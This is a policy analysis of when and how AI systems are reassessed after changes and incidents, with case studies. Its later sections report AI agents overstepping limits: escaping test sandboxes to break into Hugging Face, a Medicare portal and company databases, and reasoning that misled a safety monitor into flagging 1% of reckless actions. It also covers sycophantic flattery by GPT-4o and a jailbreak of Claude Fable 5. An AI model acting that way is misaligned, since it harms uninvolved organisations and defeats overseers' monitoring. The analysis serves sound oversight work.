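Google DeepMind also considers other companies' models when it judges the risk of misuse. A competitor's release can therefore lead both companies to revisit an earlier judgement and weaken their safeguards. This reasoning holds if the dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. It is weaker if the competitor's model is expensive or hard to obtain, or if the competitor soon fixes it. A developer that lowers its safeguards should therefore set a date to review that decision.

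### Models used inside the company

A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The public cannot misuse an unreleased model, but the model may have access to the company's code, computers and safety tests. An assessment on the day of release comes too late to address the risks from this access.

Anthropic has to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has already analysed publicly. A slow internal assessment therefore delays publication. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must also include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

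Google DeepMind reviews "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure, once a model reaches the relevant danger level. It requires an assessment of deployment safeguards against misuse only before external release, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address misuse by its own staff.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. Models at its highest danger level, "Critical", need safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal use as a separate stage between sandboxed research and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

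OpenAI applied these rules to Astra before releasing it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests over the previous few days could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1 that, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. This is good evidence that a capability trigger can work on an unreleased model, although the account comes from OpenAI itself.

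The company had been less prepared for the result. Version 2 of the framework contains no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. It calls for a halt to further development until such a standard exists, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August, after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting it. The company therefore had to settle important rules while a valuable model was waiting for release, a situation that an assurance plan written in advance should avoid.

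The EU Code covers the whole life of a model, so signatories run light tests during development. But the fixed deadline for a full assessment and a Model Report is the day the model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the timing depends much more on the trigger points the developer chose.

### Disputes over safety reports

Companies and critics have disagreed about whether a release needed its own safety report. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it usually publishes safety results. The company told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. Critics replied that better performance made a safety report more important.

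OpenAI's position is reasonable if its existing models were already more capable in every dangerous respect, but readers could not check this without the results. The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published a day later covers every "frontier model" released to the public but does not define the term. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Under the EU Code, a developer in the same position could argue that the model was similarly safe to an earlier one. It might not have to publish anything either, but it would have to give the AI Office the reasons and the benchmark comparison behind its claim.

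Another dispute concerns whether a safety report describes the version that the public receives. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) mentions a claim that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Testing an earlier version is defensible if the developer then checks that later training changed nothing important. Google DeepMind's comparison after each round of training is meant to check this. Outsiders can rarely settle such a dispute because, as Abraham and Bucknall found, providers seldom disclose which snapshot they tested.

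## Which earlier phase does a system return to, and who approves it again?

A trigger means someone must review a released system again, but it does not determine which earlier phase the system returns to. Kapusta and colleagues do not specify which findings send a system back to which phase of their framework, so developers have to decide this when they write the assurance plan.

### Matching triggers to phases

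The first phase produces the claims about the system. The second produces test results, an argument that connects the results to the claims, and a decision to accept that argument. A team can return to the earliest of these products that is no longer sound. The table applies this idea, which is inferred from the phases and is not part of the framework.

| What has changed | What reopens | Phase | Example |
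|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose, users or setting | The claims | Prepare for assurance | A hospital wants its robot to decide which patients a doctor sees first |
| A component | The tests that involve it | Establish assurance | The supplier replaces the patient-matching software |
| An assumption, which has turned out false | The argument | Establish assurance | Nurses no longer double-check the robot's readings |
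| The level of risk | The acceptance | Establish assurance | Doctors start to prescribe from the readings alone, so each error does more harm |

Reopening one part of the assurance process also reopens every part that depends on it. If the robot starts to set priorities among patients, the hospital needs new claims that no earlier test covers, so it has to repeat the testing, the argument and the acceptance for the new task. But if the official who accepted the risk retires, the successor may only need to read the existing assurance case and decide whether to accept it.

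When an assumption fails, the team may need a kind of evidence that nobody planned to collect. The team then has to return to the first phase, where it decides what evidence each claim needs.

The table omits incidents because any of these changes can cause one. Until investigators know the cause, they cannot tell which part of the assurance case is unsound.

A change in risk can also change the requirements a system has to meet. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recommends that system owners review an AI system's outputs, at least at every re-authorisation, and consider whether it belongs in a different security category. For example, a tool approved for summarising routine supply records might reveal troop movements once it combines thousands of them. The official who authorises the system decides whether to change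 its category. A higher category can bring stricter security controls, which may lead to new testing.

### Full or partial reassessment

Two published rules differ sharply on how much to repeat. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* is part of an AI assessment framework from a US think tank. Under it, vendors should immediately carry out "a new, full assessment" if any one of five things happens:

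- An update changes the system's core functions, the way it learns or the logic of its decisions.
- Someone applies the system to a new use or a new group of people.
- Evidence appears of unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance.
- Someone identifies bias, unequal effects on different groups or a constitutional problem.
- Relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

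Systems that pose a substantial risk also need reassessment every year. If a system moves to a higher risk level, work on all of that level's requirements starts immediately. If it moves into the prohibited category, it stops operating.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is less strict. Signatories may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", even in what it calls a full assessment.

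An advantage of the Council's rule is that the vendor doesn't decide which parts of an old assessment are still valid. A vendor with a contract at stake has an interest in finding that last year's bias tests still apply. A police department without AI specialists can also check whether a new assessment exists much more easily than whether a partial one covered the right things. A full assessment may also catch unexpected side effects, like those in Betley and colleagues' experiment. In criminal justice, an unnoticed effect could lead to someone losing their freedom.

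However, the rule sets no minimum size for the errors that trigger it. If a tool that summarises police reports always misspells the same street name, that is a systematic error, and the rule, read strictly, would require a full assessment. This gives vendors a reason not to look for errors. The rule can also require unnecessary work, since a new law on how long to keep data would lead the vendor to repeat accuracy tests that the law does not affect.

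Under the EU Code, assessors can spend their time on what has changed, and repairs reach users sooner. The weakness is that the signatory judges which parts of an earlier assessment are still appropriate, and the Code contains no test for this. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give the AI Office evidence of them on request, so a regulator that noticed an old result could ask why the company relied on it.

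For most systems, partial reassessment is the better default if a written change impact analysis supports each part of the earlier assessment that the team keeps. Full reassessment is better when nobody can trace the effects of a change, when many small changes have accumulated, or when the original test method was flawed. It is also easier to justify when errors can send people to prison.

Under both rules, the company that supplies the system reassesses it. The Council advises its readers to negotiate monitoring and assessment duties into their contracts, or at least to discuss triggers and data access with the vendor. Without such contract terms, a customer may have no right to demand a new assessment.

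### How much old evidence survives a change

The formula for how many trials it takes to rule out a failure rate also works in reverse. If a system has worked *n* times without a failure, and the uses were independent and similar, it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 uses.

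Now the supplier installs a new version. The bound depends heavily on whether the old record still counts.

| Uses of the new version, all without failure | Upper bound if the old record counts for nothing | Upper bound if the old record counts in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A hospital robot that makes 50 visits a day needs 60 days to reach 3,000. If the supplier released a new version every 30 days, it would collect at most 1,500 visits on each one. The upper bound on the robot's error rate would then never fall below 0.2%, even if the robot never made a mistake. Restarting the count with each version therefore penalises frequent updates, including those that make the system safer.

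Counting the old version's record in full assumes that the new version fails no more often, which is what the reassessment is supposed to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* holds that evidence about one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change". This allows reuse, but whoever wants to reuse the evidence has to give a reason.

The most direct way to recover old evidence is to replay it. If the hospital recorded its 3,000 visits, the supplier can run the new version on the recordings overnight. If the new version picks the right patient every time, it has 3,000 passes and the bound of 0.1% applies to it. This works only if the supplier did not use the recordings to develop the new version. Recordings also cannot show how a nurse or patient would react if the new version behaved differently.

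Assessors can also combine their confidence in the old version with their confidence in the change. Suppose they are 95% confident that the old version fails in fewer than 0.1% of uses, and 90% confident that the new version is at least as safe. The new version can exceed 0.1% only if at least one of these beliefs is wrong. The chance of that is at most

5% + 10% = 15%

so they can be at least 85% confident that the new version stays below 0.1%. This treats the 95% as a degree of belief, which is a looser reading than the statistics strictly allow. The sum also grows with each update. After five updates that each add 10% of doubt, the guaranteed confidence is only 45%. Old evidence can therefore support a new version for a while, but the team has to keep collecting new evidence to replace it.

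A team that carries over old successes also has to carry over old failures. One failure in *n* uses raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. A supplier that repairs the fault needs separate evidence that the repair works before it leaves the failure out of the calculation. The failure also shows that the original tests missed something, and they may have missed other faults.

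### Continued use, restriction or withdrawal

Reassessment can take weeks, and someone has to decide whether people may use the system in the meantime. Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's Code, signatories may develop, offer or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Restrictions can include changes to the licence or permitted uses.

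Measure 4.2 is less clear about the time between a discovery and a new decision. Suppose a researcher publishes a way to bypass a model's filters, and the company needs a month to reassess the risk. The company could argue that its old decision stands until it makes a new one. A regulator could reply that the reasons for the old decision no longer hold. The measure's wording on foreseeable risks supports the regulator, because a serious discovery often makes a bad result foreseeable before testing is complete.

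The safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires can help a company decide whether to keep a model in service after a new discovery about its risks. Signatories have to set a margin that allows for uncertainty, including later gains in capability, tests that underestimated the model, and people getting round the safeguards. If the discovery uses up only part of the margin, the company has a good reason to keep the model in service. If the discovery could use up the whole margin, the company should restrict the model while it investigates.

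Continued use with closer monitoring is reasonable when the worst plausible harm is mild and people can undo it. Restricting use is suitable when the problem has known limits, such as a fault that affects only one group of patients or one tool. Withdrawal is appropriate when the harm could be severe and nobody knows how far the problem extends. An assurance plan should set an end date for any interim permission, because otherwise the operator has little reason to finish the reassessment.

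Stopping a system can cause harm too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop may be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. The robot may need to move to the lowest-risk position instead. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, advises programmes to set up procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also includes a question about whether installing updates will involve risky downtime.

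### Who approves the changed system

Under the EU Code, the company reapproves its own model. It can satisfy Measure 8.1 by dividing responsibility for risk among several people and bodies. The executives who run research or product development manage the risks, and another executive, who must not be in charge of either activity, supports and monitors their work. A committee of the supervisory board or an independent body oversees the process, and an internal auditor or similar person checks that it is adequate. This gives someone who isn't responsible for launching a product a formal role in the decision. The AI Office receives the updated Model Report but does not have to approve it before the company goes ahead.

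A changed autonomous weapon may need new approval from senior officials in the US defence department. According to the passage Tradewind AI quotes from the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review before formal development and another before fielding if it differs so substantially that the original approval does not cover it. The differences that count are those in algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

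These features match several rows of the table of triggers. New missions and targets change the purpose, a new algorithm changes a component, and new countermeasures can invalidate an assumption even if the weapon stays the same. Under the directive, any of these changes can send the decision back to the same senior level. Suppose the department approved a drone for finding vehicles in open desert. Using it in a city would probably require a new senior review, but retraining it on more pictures of the same desert probably would not, unless it then behaved very differently. The passage does not specify how much change counts as "substantially", and the broader the original approval, the fewer changes fall outside it.

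### The Pentagon's push for speed

A January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War (formerly the defence secretary) put pressure on such reviews. Courtney quotes its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board appears to have the power to waive the senior review, though Courtney reports no such waiver. The board cannot waive the assessment framework that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act, because that duty is statutory.

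The memorandum's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release may affect more decisions than the waivers. A programme that replaces its model every few months changes a major component each time. Each replacement needs two senior reviews if the model controls an autonomous weapon and the change counts as substantial. This gives the programme's staff a strong reason to describe the change as minor. Speed does matter, because slow approval delays repairs and leaves soldiers with worse equipment. That is a good reason to prepare the tests in advance and limit them to what changed, but a poor reason to misclassify the change.

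Approvals also transfer poorly within the department. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's test authority would start an independent evaluation and would not have to read the Air Force's assurance case. In the Army, permission to run a system on the office network does not cover using it in the field.

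The Navy has good reason to repeat tests that depend on the engine, because a turbine wears out differently at sea, but much less reason to ignore the Air Force's findings on, say, the security of the training data. The memorandum gives the department's chief AI officer authority to make organisations recognise each other's approvals faster. Courtney, who points out that the Barrier Removal Board deals with obstacles case by case after they arise, recommends a tiered certification pathway.

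### The withdrawal and return of two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government reopened the approval of an AI model already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

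On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees and contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

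Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence behind the order. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

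Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that this review took place before the government lifted the controls.

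The models returned in stages, starting on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on July 1. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved.

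According to the published accounts, the withdrawal was much broader than the reassessment that followed. Everyone lost access to both models, but the repair addressed one technique used against one model's safeguards. If CAISI also found the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the review left most of the original judgement unchanged.

The government still had a case for acting fast. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 relies on safeguards to block those abilities. When officials learn of a way around the safeguards, they cannot immediately know how far it reaches. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The technical comparison supports this objection, because withdrawing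 Fable 5 did not take the demonstrated ability away from attackers. However, the comparison comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting Fable 5 restored.

The approval process was also unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the executive order on AI from earlier that month disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. The government had in effect used export controls to require reapproval.

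In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Without a published procedure, a developer cannot write into its assurance plan which discoveries would lead to a model's withdrawal or what evidence would end the withdrawal. Anthropic had asked for a process set out in law that would let the government block unsafe releases on technical grounds.

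Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The scale could link each level to a response, with repair for a minor bypass and withdrawal only for a severe one. Governments have a reason to take part, because the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it.

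### An invented example: a hospital robot from incident to reapproval

The following case is invented, including all its numbers. Only the type of robot comes from MITRE's pilot.

A hospital's robot makes 50 visits a day to measure vital signs. Before each reading, it scans the patient's wristband and compares the patient's face with the photo in the medical record. The hospital accepted the robot based on the claim that it would write to the wrong record in fewer than 0.2% of visits. The argument for this claim relied on the assumption that the two checks would fail independently.

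After 3,000 visits without a known error, the robot enters Anna Berg's low blood pressure in the record of Anne Berg, a patient on another ward. A doctor stops Anne's blood pressure tablets. She feels ill for a day and recovers.

A nurse reports the error. Nobody knows the cause yet, so the duty manager, whom the plan names for such cases, takes the robot out of service. Nurses then measure vital signs by hand. A technician saves the software version, settings and logs. The hospital informs both patients and the supplier.

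On day 3, investigators find that a clerk opened Anne's record by mistake when Anna arrived. The clerk printed Anna's wristband from that record and saved Anna's photo in it, so both of the robot's checks confirmed the wrong record. The version that passed the original assessment makes the same mistake, so no later update caused it. The assumption that the two checks were independent was false from the start.

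The error count alone would not end the approval. One failure in 3,001 visits gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 4.7/3,001, or 0.16%, which is still below 0.2%. But the hospital reopens the argument because it no longer has a sound explanation for the low rate, which could rise as soon as the admissions desk hires inexperienced clerks.

From day 4 the robot may work again, provided a nurse first asks each patient for their date of birth and checks it against the record. This takes time, but it blocks the known failure.

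The supplier then writes software that lets the robot ask for the date of birth itself. If the patient cannot answer or the date does not match, the robot calls a nurse. The hospital decides how much of the old assessment to reopen.

| Part of the assurance case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Keep | The purpose, wards and patients are the same |
| Tests of the pulse and blood pressure readings | Keep, but repeat a small sample | The camera and its software are the same |
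| Tests of patient matching | Reopen | The robot has a new step |
| Argument that the checks fail independently | Reopen | Both checks relied on the admissions desk |
| Acceptance of the risk | Reopen | The approver relied on the failed argument |

The testers replay the 3,000 recorded visits in which the robot had made no error and confirm that the wristband and face checks still work with the new software. The recordings contain no answers about dates of birth, so they cannot be used to test the new step. To test it, staff play patients in 60 staged admissions with the wrong record. The robot catches all 60, which puts the upper bound on the share it misses at about 5%. Finally, the robot makes 300 real visits while nurses check every entry. None is wrong, but 300 visits are too few to bring the upper bound on the error rate below 1%, which is five times the accepted level.

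On day 36 the case goes to the hospital's clinical safety committee, which accepted the original case. Neither the supplier nor the manager of the robot programme has a vote. The committee accepts the new argument because the date of birth comes from the patient, not the admissions desk. However, nurses must keep checking every entry until the new version has completed 1,500 visits without a wrong record, since 3/1,500 is 0.2%. The 300 supervised visits count, so this takes another 24 days. A single wrong entry in that time would bring back the earlier restriction and reopen the argument.

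The robot makes no such error, and on day 60 the committee ends the extra checks. The committee also adds the admissions desk to the assumptions in the assurance case. The hospital must now review the robot's approval before it changes how clerks admit patients.

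## Did recent incidents lead to reassessment?

In five well-documented cases from 2023 to 2026, companies usually withdrew a faulty change or stopped the risky activity soon after they understood the problem, and then tightened their procedures. They rarely reopened the approval of the system itself. A regulator suspended permission to operate only in the driverless-car case. In two cases, the company took weeks or months to discover the problem.

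### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

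The update had generally done well in OpenAI's usual checks, which included automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and an A/B test of how a small group of users rated and used the new version. The company's safety tests mostly concerned deliberate misuse, although they also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide.

The only warnings came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem. The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against good quantitative results. It released the update because the test users liked it, a decision it later described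 as "the wrong call".

A/B tests are poor at detecting flattery because people tend to like it. A good rating could mean that the model was useful or that it was telling users what they wanted to hear. Training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. To catch this kind of problem, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect of planned changes.

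OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI reversed its approval of the update within days and restored the previous version. That version had also been released without a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI did not publish a sycophancy score for it. Restoring it was still sensible because it gave more balanced answers, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the company reassessed it.

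OpenAI changed its release rules more than it changed the model. It promised that problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, and its release notes had contained too little information.

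The investigation also highlighted that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. This change was unrelated to the update, and OpenAI fully recognised it only after the update failed.

### An unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else.

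Grok's replies on X are public, so users could see the problem. xAI published its explanation on May 16. It acknowledged that someone had bypassed its code review for prompt changes but did not disclose who, according to Neowin. Without knowing who made the change and how, outsiders cannot judge whether the new controls would have prevented it.

xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. It also planned a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems miss, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

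Nobody had approved this change, so there was no approval of it to reassess. But the change called into question an assumption behind every earlier approval of Grok, that the chatbot runs on a prompt somebody has reviewed. That assumption had already failed in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and President Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed a rogue employee's unapproved edit. After two such failures in three months, a plan should require a reassessment of who can change the system and a search for other unreviewed edits. xAI wrote that it had investigated thoroughly, but it did not mention any new tests of Grok in its statement.

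A published prompt gives outsiders part of the version record, but they cannot verify that it is the prompt in use. According to The Decoder, xAI later had to reverse other prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers. Better protection against unauthorised edits does little good if developers release their own changes without adequate tests.

### Claude models that entered real systems during tests

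On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. In these tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

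Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems and then entered a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

Anthropic acted quickly once it started to look. It stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day, July 23, and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. But the earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had the evidence in its logs all along, but it had usually run automated reviews on only a sample of such records.

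The July search also missed some records. In August, while preparing material for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found another set of test runs with internet access. They revealed a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January 2026. Anthropic had therefore approved the finished model without knowing about this incident. After the discovery, it scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe. The scan also found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the method worked.

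Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly.

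The revised diagnosis means that more has to be reassessed. If a misconfigured test environment were the only fault, Anthropic could fix it and keep its earlier conclusions about the models. But a model's recklessness is also a reason to doubt claims about its behaviour in other settings. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

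Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident:

| Model | Runs with at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

These percentages probably overstate the danger, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly suspected a simulation. Still, the comparison is good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to cause harm under these conditions, and that Anthropic's tests before release had failed to show it.

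Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents reported in July. But a monitor meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. Any assurance case that relies on this monitor needs revision. Anthropic has added another classifier to its internal monitoring while it works on the problem.

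The investigation led Anthropic to reassess a decision it had made before releasing Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model. One had practised on tasks that it could not complete within the rules, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to evidence that people liked the product than to weak warning signs.

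The conditions for restarting the tests were much clearer than those for keeping the models in service. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, paused its own tests for a shorter time, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Before resuming its own tests, it installed a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment and moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments. Some training tasks stayed suspended until someone could review them by hand.

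Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices. By default, they should keep the tests off the internet and verify this before each evaluation. They should confirm that the model can solve the task within the rules, state what is off limits, and monitor the test live so they can end it if the model goes too far.

Anthropic announced no comparable pause for Mythos 5 itself. At the end of August, selected partners still had access to the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic was still writing rules for them. The new evidence was serious enough to deserve a published decision on that access, though there are reasons to let trusted defenders keep a powerful tool.

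Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to correct its first explanation. METR's investigation should provide a better check because it covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

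OpenAI searched its own records after the Hugging Face incident and found a breach in Australia. An internal AI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, had been assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

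Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
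| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email, almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach |

The email arrived 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a review of billions of test and training runs, and then at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The second delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information, deleted data or kept its access, but Services Australia could not check that conclusion or repair the portal until it knew about the breach.

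OpenAI sent its warning to an agency's address for security tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and a weekend passed before its staff began to validate the report. A developer cannot keep a contact for every organisation its agents might reach, but its plan can name a national cybersecurity authority in each country and require a phone call for serious cases. Public agencies also need a faster way to identify such warnings.

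According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the Australian government made the breach public in September. On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded.

OpenAI may have missed earlier opportunities to reassess its tests. According to a letter to the company from US congressman Greg Casar, OpenAI's agents first crossed the boundary to the internet on May 26, more than three weeks before the Medicare breach. Its security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the evaluations continued. Stopping them on June 27 would have been too late to prevent the Medicare breach, but it might have led OpenAI to discover that breach sooner and prevented the Hugging Face incident in July. The letter is a critic's summary of OpenAI's reports, so it is weaker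 evidence than the reports themselves.

OpenAI changed how it discloses such events. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and reporting unexpected behaviour, together with six reports. In October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. These steps deal with containing agents and reporting incidents, but they don't show whether OpenAI also reviewed its approval of any released model closely related to the agent.

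The Australian government reviewed its own arrangements. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". One recommendation is for a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government has not released the full review, so outsiders cannot check how well the recommendations fit its findings.

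### Whether EU law reaches tests

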